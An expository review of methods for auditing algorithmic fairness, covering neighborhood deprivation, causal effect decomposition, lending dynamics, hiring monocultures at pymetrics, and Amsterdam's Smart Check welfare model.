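Many data sets used in fairness research contain no addresses, so they cannot support analysis by neighborhood. To show what they leave out, Tang and colleagues linked 2023 census records from California to the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks neighborhoods by socioeconomic disadvantage. The median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. An audit by race and sex would put all these women in one subgroup. But areas that the index ranks as disadvantaged have low incomes partly by definition. People who earn more can also move to less deprived areas, so the figures do not show that the areas reduced anyone's income.

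The second demonstration avoids the first of these problems. It uses records of about 45,000 patients of OSF HealthCare, a US health system, from 2012 to 2022. White women in deprived areas had their first recorded breast-cancer screening more than three years later on average than white women in well-off areas, although the system applied the same guideline everywhere. Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 new screenings in the deprived areas. About 1,367 women had their first screening before or at the onset of a cancer when ages at screening followed the existing pattern, compared with about 1,461 when they followed the pattern from the well-off areas. Tang and colleagues do not claim to have shown what causes the delay, which could reflect transport, access to clinics or something else. Some women may also have had earlier screenings that the records do not cover.

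In a third test, which concerns AI predictions directly, Tang and colleagues trained six models to predict income and adjusted them to satisfy demographic parity among African American, white and Asian people. Before the adjustment, the largest racial gap in the rate of high-income predictions was between 11.5 and 14.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Afterwards it was 2.5 points or less overall, but still between 4.8 and 17.6 points within the most deprived areas. One of the models predicted a high income for 76% of African American people in the least deprived areas and 46% in the most deprived. The test shows that parity by race can coexist with large gaps by place, although chance may explain some of the differences, since Tang and colleagues report no margins of error.

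The proposed remedy is "social determinant parity", which compares a system's outcomes across levels of deprivation, as demographic parity compares them across groups. It needs no data on race, which is useful where privacy law restricts such data. Unlike ordinary group metrics, however, its result depends on where the area boundaries lie. A district that combines a rich suburb with a poor one may look average. Tang and colleagues therefore advise auditors to repeat the analysis with larger and smaller areas. They also warn that a company could use neighborhood data as a lawful-looking substitute for race, and recommend using these variables only in audits unless there is a clear, documented reason to use them in decisions about individuals.

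### A quota in two regions

Tang and colleagues use a model of college admissions to argue that a remedy based only on race can create a new disadvantage. The model has a rich region and a poor region, and minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor one. Applicants from the rich region tend to have higher scores, but race makes no difference to scores within each region. The college reserves a larger share of places for minority applicants than their share of the population.

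Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and that the college has 100 places, of which it reserves 40 for them. It then admits 20% of minority applicants and 7.5% of the others. In the model these rates apply in both regions, so a minority applicant from the rich region must be in the top 20% there, while a majority applicant from the poor region must be in the top 7.5% there. Which of them needs the higher score depends on how far apart the regions are:

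- If only 5% of applicants in the poor region reach the score that 20% reach in the rich region, the majority applicant from the poor region needs a lower score.
- If 15% reach it, the majority applicant from the poor region needs a higher score, despite having had the worse schools.

The quota is therefore more likely to burden poor majority applicants as the regions become more equal, which Tang and colleagues describe as a paradox. But the paradox depends on the proof's assumption that the college admits the same share of each racial group from both regions, which a racial quota does not require. If the college used one cut-off for minority applicants and another for everyone else, majority applicants from the poor region would always need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region, however unequal the regions were. The paradox would then disappear, but the general point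 would still hold, because a quota by race alone does nothing for poor majority applicants.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal analysis can help work out how much of a gap arises in the decision and how much arises earlier. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) uses the case to explain the method before criticizing it.

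An invented university with two departments and the same overall rates shows how the method works:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to math, which admits 60% | 600 | 375 |
| Apply to history, which admits 20% | 400 | 625 |
| Admitted | 440 (44%) | 350 (35%) |

The analyst first draws a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from sex to admission, and two more run from sex to department and from department to admission. The direct effect of sex is the part that does not pass through the choice of department. For a given department d it is

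P(A = 1 | do(S = female), do(D = d)) − P(A = 1 | do(S = male), do(D = d)),

where A is admission, S is sex and D is department. The term "do" means setting a variable from outside, as an experimenter would, and not just observing it. Here the direct effect is zero in both departments. The indirect effect is nine points, because women's admission rate would rise from 35% to 44% if they chose departments in the same proportions as men.

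A path-specific analysis extends this to longer diagrams. Sex might influence career plans, which influence the choice of department, which influences admission. The analyst estimates the effect along each path, then makes a separate moral judgment about which paths are unfair. Using the same estimates for the invented university, an auditor who regards the choice of department as free would report no discrimination, while one who thinks earlier discouragement shaped that choice would report nine points.

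The estimates depend on the diagram being correct. If an unrecorded factor such as aptitude affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission, comparisons within departments can give the wrong direct effect. Analysts can debate such errors and redraw the diagram, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise an objection that no change to the diagram would answer.

### Whether sex or race can change on its own

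The objection concerns modularity, the assumption that each arrow represents a separate mechanism, so that an analyst can change one and leave the others as they were. The argument has four steps:

1. To isolate the direct effect of sex, the analyst must imagine cutting the link between sex and the choice of department while everything else about sex stays the same.
2. Links of this kind are part of what sex means as a social category. Being a woman, in the society that produced the data, partly consists in people treating one as less suited to math.
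3. Cutting the link would therefore change the category itself.
4. The direct effect in the imagined world is then the effect of a different category, and it may say little about discrimination in the actual one.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the second step with a comparison to religion. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what makes someone Catholic, not effects of Catholicism. Philosophers call this relation constitutive. Similarly, having two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom is what makes a molecule water, not something that causes it to become water. If all Catholics instead attended Saturday services at a synagogue, it would make no sense to assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same effects on an employer's decisions.

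They also ask why a direct effect of sex should matter morally. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but few people would call it discrimination in the same sense, because earlobes do not affect how people live. Rejecting women is different because sex affects schooling, work and much else. A method that removes those effects would also remove what makes the rejection discriminatory. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about race, and warns that asking what would have happened if someone had been of another race may require an incoherent theory of what race is.

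Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher can run an experiment that tells a decision-maker that a particular Catholic rejects papal infallibility and observe the response. They object to treating the result as the effect of Catholicism with everything else removed, and they extend this objection to the usual interpretation of audits that change the name on a résumé.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) replies that a causal model can include race even if race is not separable from its social features. It treats race as a high-level variable made up of lower-level attributes and relations, much as the temperature of a gas is made up of the motion of its molecules. Nobody can change the temperature without changing the motion, but temperature still has effects. Likewise, race causes an outcome if changing some of the features that make up race changes the outcome.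 *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) also avoids the modularity assumption, but does so with "backtracking" counterfactuals. These keep the causal laws fixed and describe how earlier circumstances would have had to differ for a person to receive a different decision.

The first reply is enough to defend a résumé audit. If a tool gives a lower score after an auditor replaces a white-sounding name with a Black-sounding one, a feature connected with race has changed the outcome. The reply is less helpful for splitting a gap into direct and indirect effects, because the analyst must still decide which features are part of the category. The nine-point gap is a direct effect of sex if the choice of department partly constitutes sex, and an indirect effect if it does not. Auditors who report path-specific effects should therefore explain how they drew this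 line and whether moving it changes their conclusion.

Tang and colleagues object, more practically, that most of these diagrams start with a person's race or sex and so have no place for neighborhoods. One applicant's race does not cause the air pollution in a district, and one applicant's income can affect neighbors too. They suggest adding school funding, pollution and similar conditions to the diagrams as things a government could change. This gives the analysis a clearer practical meaning but requires data on whole communities.

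### Equal approval rates and later inequality

A decision can also change the circumstances on which later decisions depend. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, model this with repeated loans. Each applicant has a probability π of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone whose π is at or above a threshold β. The probabilities then change as follows:

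- A borrower who pays on time gains k, because timely payment improves credit and home ownership builds wealth.
- A borrower who pays late loses ck, where c is the severity of the penalty.
- A refused applicant stays at the same π.

If a borrower gains k by paying on time, loses ck by paying late, and has probability π of paying on time, the expected change for that borrower is k[π − c(1 − π)]. This is positive only if π is above c ÷ (1 + c). If the penalty for paying late is twice the gain from paying on time, c is 2, and a loan is expected to help only people with more than a two-thirds chance of paying on time.

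Suppose that k is 0.1 and c is 2, and that there are two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people have a π of 0.8 and 50 have a π of 0.6. In the second, 50 have a π of 0.8 and 50 have a π of 0.4. The averages are 0.70 and 0.60. The table shows the expected averages after one round of loans:

| Lender's policy | Approval rates | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loans | 0% and 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
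| Approve at 0.7 or above | 50% and 50% | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Approve everyone | 100% and 100% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Approve at 0.5 or above | 100% and 50% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

The second and third policies both satisfy demographic parity, so an audit of approval rates would give them the same perfect score. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender helps equal numbers in each group by equal amounts, so the gap stays at 0.10. When it approves everyone, the gap widens to 0.13 because the people at 0.4 often pay late and are harmed as a result. The second group ends up worse off than if nobody had received a loan.

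Only the threshold of 0.5 narrows the gap, and it does so by harming the first group. At that threshold, the lender approves the people at 0.6, who on average lose from their loans, while the second group is no better off than at 0.7. Zhang and Hosoi state that no common threshold can narrow the gap when the first group is ahead throughout the range. This example contradicts that result, so it seems to need a further condition, such as that the lender approves only people who gain on average. The example still fits their weaker conclusion that a lender using a single threshold cannot reduce the inequality without making the better-off group worse off than it could have been.

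Over many rounds, each group in the model splits in two. With a lending threshold of π = 0.7, a borrower at 0.8 who pays late drops to 0.6 and can never borrow again. About 76% of the people who start at 0.8 eventually reach a π of 1, and the other 24% fall below the threshold permanently.

Zhang and Hosoi call changing c instead of the threshold a "structural intervention". If the lender in the example approves everyone but c falls to 0.5, the averages become 0.755 and 0.64. Both groups gain, but the gap is still 0.115. If c falls to zero for only the second group, its average rises to 0.66 and the gap shrinks to 0.05. Real measures of this kind include a smaller drop in credit score after one missed payment, or forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments in a crisis. Offering such terms to only one racial group would raise legal problems.

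The paper scores each policy by combining equality between the groups with the overall benefit. In the simulations, a policymaker who cares mainly about equality often does best by changing the threshold at the first group's expense. One who cares mainly about the overall benefit more often prefers reducing the penalty for the second group, which has more room to improve. But the published formula counts the size of each group's change and ignores its direction, so a loss would score as well as an equal gain. If the simulations used the formula as published, their recommendations are unreliable.

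Zhang and Hosoi also applied the model to 2021 mortgage applications in Massachusetts. Those records do not show who later paid late, so they used a simple model trained on other loans to estimate each applicant's risk from four features, such as loan size. The estimates were more favorable for white applicants than for Black applicants throughout the range, the condition under which the original model predicts lasting inequality. They then ran the simulation for 20 rounds. When c was below 1, both groups eventually reached near-certain repayment without any intervention. When c was above 1 and a large reduction was possible, the best policy was to reduce c for everyone.

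This demonstrates the model but is not evidence about Massachusetts, because nobody measured k or c, and real borrowers do not reapply for their mortgage every few months. The conclusions of such models also depend heavily on the rule for updating people's prospects. Zhang and Hosoi describe an earlier lending model in which requiring equal rates sometimes left a disadvantaged group worse off. They also describe a model with a slightly different rule, in which similar requirements sometimes helped the groups converge. An auditor can use a simulation to find out which facts matter most, such as how much a missed payment harms a borrower, but must then collect those facts.

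### One vendor and 1,746 positions

Real data on many employers are rare. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such data from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk tolerance and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average it turns down 41.8% of applications. Each position receives about 2,400 applications, so a recruiter is unlikely to look at the rejected ones.

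The pooled selection rates were 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, so the software passed the four-fifths rule. But the US guidelines apply to each job separately, and pooling can hide large differences. Suppose the software selects 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants for one position, and the reverse for another. If both positions have equal numbers of applicants from each group, the pooled ratio is 1.00, although the ratio for each position is 0.67.

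Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position with enough data. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
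| Asian | 53.3% | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Women | 55.1% | 17 (1.8%) | 0.6% |
| Men | 55.7% | 1 (0.1%) | 0.02% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 56 (8.5%) | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 71 (9.7%) | 35.4% |

The 10.6% represents 82 of the 772 positions that had enough data on Black applicants, not a share of all 1,746. Without the statistical correction, it would be 17.6%. The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is higher, at 29,320, because many more of them applied.

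The pooled and separate results probably differ mainly because most positions had smaller gaps, which diluted the larger ones. Positions that favored Black applicants explain little of the difference, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Even grouping positions by type of work hid adverse impact in most cases. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but one position in six had adverse impact on them. Audits that pool employers, as New York City's law allows, could miss the same pattern.

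In the intersectional results, reported in an appendix, Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on their subgroup more often than Black men's did, and far more often than the figure for Black applicants as a whole would suggest. The second gap arises partly because the tests use different comparison groups. The single-axis test compares Black applicants with the best-treated racial group, while the intersectional test compares Black women with the best-treated combination of race and sex, which usually has a higher selection rate. The pooled selection rates show almost no interaction between race and sex. They were 53.0% for Black women, 52.0% for Black men, 58.2% for white women and 58.3% for white men, so the interaction contrast is (53.0 − 58.2) − (52.0 − 58.3) = +1.1 points, slightly in Black women's favor. Pooling hid the racial gaps at individual positions,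 so it could hide interactions there too, and the study does not report a contrast for each position.

Almost 60% of applicants did not report their race, and 52% did not report their sex. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing values, and they expect to have undercounted the affected applications as a result. The rates could also be too high or too low if people who withhold their race perform differently from those who report it.

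The finding is striking because the games include no questions about race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before release. An outside team funded by the company had examined seven models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. A model can meet that constraint on its test data and still have an adverse impact among actual applicants.

### Systemic rejection

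Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many employers depending on the same or similar algorithms. This is a structural concern because each employer's tool may be defensible on its own, but together the tools can shut someone out of work. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the same vendor, HireVue.

Bommasani and colleagues measure systemic rejection as the share of people who applied to k positions and received no recommendation from any of them. Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the study compares this share with a baseline of independence. For someone who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to s_k, the baseline chance of rejection everywhere is

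(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k),

and the baseline for all applicants is the average of these chances. If two positions each reject 40% of applicants, independent decisions would reject 16% of people from both. If the positions share one model, they reject the same 40% twice.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have received none. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with roughly 0.02% under the same assumption. The observed rate was also above the study's own, more precise baseline for every number of applications. But 84% of all applicants applied to just one position, and only 522 applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people.

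Sharing a model explains little of this excess. Different companies shared 42 models, but very few people applied to two companies that used the same one. The more common cause is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so different models that gave similar weight to the same results tended to reach similar decisions.

To check the baseline, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed a field experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. They treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one applicant, and counted a missing callback as a rejection:

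| Applications | Rejected everywhere | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 15 | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The observed rates did not differ significantly from the baseline (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to having one vendor assess everyone.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, and independent recruiters without shared software would often turn down the same weak candidates, so some excess over the baseline is likely in any real labor market. A fairer test would follow real applicants across employers that use different vendors or none, but nobody seems to have such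 data. The study establishes that the outcomes were correlated, but not how much a monoculture added to the correlation.

Because a pymetrics model always produces the same output for the same game results, the company could also calculate how people would have fared at jobs they never applied for, which labor economists could not do with human recruiters. It ran the game results of 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations.

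Since nobody applies for every job, Bommasani and colleagues then limited each person to models connected with their actual applications. Two models were connected if at least one real applicant had been assessed by both. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers drew models at random from each person's set and found that an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. Avoiding rejection everywhere takes only one recommendation, and a recommendation only gets the application in front of a recruiter.

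The study has no data on how well applicants would have done the jobs or whether the games predict performance, so it does not show that the rejections were mistaken. Some people may have been rejected everywhere because they were unsuited to every job they applied for. This missing evidence matters less for the findings on adverse impact, which can justify an investigation without it, although an employer could still defend a test by showing that it is valid. The study also does not report systemic rejection by race, so it is not evidence that monoculture causes Black applicants to be rejected everywhere more often than others.

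The data end in 2022 and come from games, so the figures may not apply to tools that read résumés, including those built on current language models. Similar correlations could arise among résumé tools, even those from competing vendors, because models can reject the same people if they share training data or an underlying model. Checking this would require records that link the same applicants across employers, which usually only the vendors hold. Bommasani and colleagues had access to the pymetrics data until the end of 2025, under an agreement that required them to delete it then. They recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

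## Auditing purpose, context and participation

Fairness metrics do not measure whether a system's purpose is justified. An auditor can report how often a fraud-detection model wrongly flags each group without asking whether a government should score welfare applicants. Madaio and colleagues criticize this omission in education research, where one study compared how accurately software detected boredom and frustration in urban and rural students. Equal accuracy would not show whether schools should monitor students' emotions. Several researchers therefore want audits to cover a system's purpose, the institution that uses it and the views of the people it affects.

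### Green's three steps

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, contrasts formal and substantive algorithmic fairness. Formal fairness applies one standard to everyone at the moment of decision. Substantive fairness also considers the conditions that made people different beforehand and the consequences for them afterwards. Green proposes three steps:

1. Diagnose the inequality. The auditor asks whether group differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decisions make that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, ordinary fairness metrics are enough.
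2. Identify reforms. "Relational" reforms reduce the differences between groups before the decision. "Structural" reforms reduce the harm that follows from an unfavorable decision.
3. Consider whether an algorithm would help to carry out those reforms. It may not.

Green's main example is US courts' use of risk scores such as COMPAS to decide which defendants to jail before trial. Black defendants reoffend at higher recorded rates, which Green attributes to both disadvantage and policing patterns. Jail makes conviction more likely and later employment less likely. Relational reforms would include better access to education, welfare and housing. A structural reform would be to stop jailing people accused of minor offenses, or to offer high-risk defendants support instead of jail. Algorithms could help find people who need support or speed up the removal of old criminal records.

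Suppose a risk score perfectly predicts who would reoffend, identifying 40 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants, and the court jails those 60. The score satisfies both calibration and equalized odds, but Black defendants are twice as likely to go to jail. If the court then releases half of the high-risk defendants in each group because they face minor charges, it jails 20 Black defendants and 10 white defendants. The reform halves both the number of people in jail and the gap between the groups, but an auditor who looked only at the ratio of jail rates would see no improvement, because that ratio is still two to one.

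Green says that such reforms escape the conflict between calibration and equalized odds, but the mathematical result still holds. Relational reforms could eventually remove the conflict by equalizing base rates, but this might take decades. Structural reforms leave the conflict in place but make it matter less. A judge with a hearing tomorrow must still use scores that are miscalibrated or have unequal error rates. Support can also be scarce, and a score used to ration it can wrongly leave people out. Green's argument is therefore a good reason to look beyond the choice of metric, but the choice is still necessary.

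The first step also leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment. Green gives no threshold for deciding when a difference reflects a hierarchy, and expects that it will in many high-stakes decisions. The step therefore works no better as a pass-or-fail test than the concept of structural discrimination does.

### Ten desiderata

Mirsch and colleagues extend Green's approach to intersectionality with ten desiderata, in four groups:

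| Concern | Desiderata | What an auditor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about knowledge | 1. Question whether the decision process is neutral. 2. State the standpoint of the people involved. 3. Name oppression precisely. | Look for skills that a hiring tool fails to recognize. Publish who did the audit and what they assumed. Write "racism" or "sexism" instead of "bias" where the evidence supports it. |
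| Subgroups | 4. Question social categories. 5. Do not rank forms of oppression. | Record who defined each category and why. Let people describe themselves. Choose subgroups for their relevance to the setting, even if data on them are scarce. |
| The system's setting | 6. Map power. 7. Expect small changes to have large and unequal effects. 8. Match the purpose to the context and the effects. 9. Examine privilege as well as disadvantage. | Find out who ordered the system and who controls the data. Follow people after the decision. Compare the system with non-technical alternatives. Check whether it overrates advantaged groups. |
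| Positive uses | 10. Look for ways the system could promote justice. | Use data to find hidden disadvantage, such as delivery services that neglect poor areas. |

Mirsch and colleagues illustrate the sixth desideratum with a German-language model, used in job placement, that might rate Black migrant women as having "low integration potential". An output audit would compare scores between subgroups. A wider audit would also examine whether the job requires standard German, whether the model penalizes accents and how caseworkers use the score. For some jobs, language skill is a legitimate requirement, so the same gap in scores could be acceptable in one placement and unfair in another.

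The seventh requires evidence of what happened after the decision. In one labor-market program, the allocation of places met the chosen fairness criteria, but unemployment did not fall afterwards because the model had underestimated women's risk of long-term unemployment.

The fifth is hard to follow literally, because an auditor with limited time has to examine some subgroups before others. Mirsch and colleagues recommend starting with the people whom existing data and institutions most neglect. This still puts some groups first, but it does not imply that their oppression is worse.

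The sixth and eighth desiderata allow an auditor to recommend against using a system. Mirsch and colleagues consider this necessary when the foreseeable harm comes mainly from structural conditions that the system cannot fix, or when reducing the harm would take knowledge or resources unavailable to the system. The first condition is so broad that it might cover the accurate mortgage model described earlier, even though the lender's staff could make worse decisions without it. An auditor should therefore compare the system with whatever would replace it. Mirsch and colleagues imply such a comparison when they say that a system must not intensify oppression, but they do not explain how to make it.

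Mirsch and colleagues call the desiderata minimal requirements but reject their use as a checklist, so there is no set threshold for meeting them. A company could therefore easily follow them superficially, by publishing a statement of its standpoint, holding one workshop and claiming to have met several. Mirsch and colleagues also acknowledge that the desiderata are often complex and costly to implement, and call for feasibility studies and real cases.

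### From criticism to advice

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Anaelia Ovalle and colleagues reviewed how AI fairness research uses intersectionality. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning" and selected 30 papers from AI conferences, journals and books. They took six themes from Collins and Bilge, wrote three or four questions for each, and counted a paper as addressing a theme if it answered at least one of that theme's questions. Complexity, which in this field often just means considering many subgroups, appeared in 97% of the papers. Social justice and inequality each appeared in 83%, relationships between social categories and structures in 60%, social context in 57% and power in 53%.

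Of the 22 papers that cited intersectionality scholarship, 14 discussed power, compared with two of the other eight. These figures probably overstate how deeply the papers engaged with each theme, because answering one question was enough to count. Only 7% of papers answered three or more questions on relationships, for example. The sample is also small, and some papers had only one annotator. The review measures what researchers write about, which may not match how useful their methods are, since a paper can reveal a serious disparity affecting Black women without mentioning power.

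In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) collected practical advice for AI experts. They began with 268 papers that mentioned intersectionality, all from two AI ethics conferences, and kept 63 that used the term in the broader sense. They sorted 206 recommendations from these papers into five themes: working with other disciplines, reflecting on the team's own position in society, sharing control with affected communities, analyzing power and context, and being critical of data and metrics.

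Some of the specific advice is that teams should pay community members for their time, teach them enough about AI to take part, and record disagreements along with each decision. Recording disagreements lets outsiders see how an auditor used their discretion, though it does not remove that discretion. Teams should also let people complain collectively and anonymously, because borrowers in India, for example, may be ashamed to complain alone or may suffer for it. Before the technical work starts, teams should ask whether AI suits the problem.

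Vethman and colleagues discussed draft recommendations with 27 people at a workshop hosted by a Dutch research institute, and revised the wording in response. Participants valued the advice, but some feared applying it imperfectly, and others said that funders sometimes require an AI solution regardless of the problem. The workshop tested whether interested professionals found the advice usable, but it did not test whether the advice makes systems fairer. Vethman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the recommendations against the priorities of activists or people harmed by AI.

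### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam combined metrics with consultation when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which began in 2019. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. An employee would check the result, according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, and flagged applications were not automatically rejected. But investigators could demand bank records or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing.

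The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analyzed the model with the city's cooperation. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned the totals. The first model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
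| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who needed no investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely. The figures differ because human reviewers judged that only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. On the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, because flags on them were more often wrong. All but the first measure depend on human judgments of who needed investigating, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

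The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the past cases used in training, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. The gap on the city's chosen measure almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap between people without children and full-time parents, whose results the city had not checked.

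In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse gives no margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much of this was chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the sexes about 16% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would produce such a gap about 3% of the time.

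Lighthouse also found that the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, says instead that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it published its data and code. But Lighthouse also says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so any comparison with them is uncertain.

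### The Participation Council

The city also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and advocates. City staff presented the plan in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that the model would affect people's fundamental rights. It objected to the use of birth year as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. It also considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project.

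The digital-rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. Neither the city's published checks nor Lighthouse's analysis tested such combinations, though the city already had the data to test at least the combination of sex and nationality.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. De Zwart had recommended this earlier that month. The elected city council accepted the decision the following April.

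Metrics showed that the first model was biased, that the bias reversed in the pilot and that results were worse for parents. They also showed that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, a problem the city would have missed if it had tested only the model. Consultation raised questions that the city's metrics could not answer, such as whether it was right to score every applicant to find a small number of cases of fraud. De Zwart also proposed using an algorithm instead to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

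It is less clear how much the consultation affected the final decision. The city continued the project for 20 months after the Participation Council told it to stop, and ended it only after the pilot results. The council's opposition may still have made those results harder to defend politically. Openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial, but the changes it directly attributes to the council are the removal of variables and more care with personal data. The council was discontinued in 2024.

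Mirsch and colleagues would give affected communities the power to veto the use of data and models. A veto would have prevented Amsterdam from ignoring the council, but it would also have let a small advisory body overrule elected officials. As with any consultation, the city could have weakened the process by choosing agreeable representatives. Vethman and colleagues advise teams to check whether they have heard only from the most privileged members of a marginalized group. A veto in March 2022 would have ended the project before the bias test that May, although the city could have tested its caseworkers for bias without building a model.

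The city estimated that the whole project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte (Pulitzer Center). This covers both development and testing, so the cost of the audit alone is unknown. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year, enough to justify even an expensive audit, but it never achieved those savings. One city council member thought the money might have been better spent on staff to contact people in person.

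### Evidence of better outcomes

Amsterdam ended Smart Check after testing and public criticism, but this is not evidence that welfare applicants were better off afterwards. The city returned to caseworkers whose decisions it had itself found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. Rotterdam suspended a similar model after Lighthouse found bias in it, so an outside audit can also help end a system without the kind of consultation Amsterdam held.

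Some outcomes depend on reforms outside the audit. Green reports that several US jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies without an increase in reoffending. This supports one of Green's proposed reforms, but it does not show that an audit would persuade a court to adopt it. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, also argues in the Cursor article *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination requires addressing its deeper causes.

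Better safeguards may not win people's consent either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI and did not overcome their basic opposition to it. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in development, but its findings on trust do not show that this reduces wrongful decisions. Researchers could test this by comparing wrongful investigations, delayed payments and debts at agencies that adopt these wider audits with those at similar agencies that test only outputs.

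## Stereotypes and group differences in generated text

Selection rates and error rates suit systems that decide something about a person. They are a poor fit for a chatbot that writes stories, biographies or answers to open questions, because it doesn't accept or reject anyone and many answers are acceptable. A job applicant also has a race and a sex before a tool processes the application, while a fictional character has only those the text suggests, often only through a name. Auditors of generated text therefore have to find something else to count and decide what a fair count would be.

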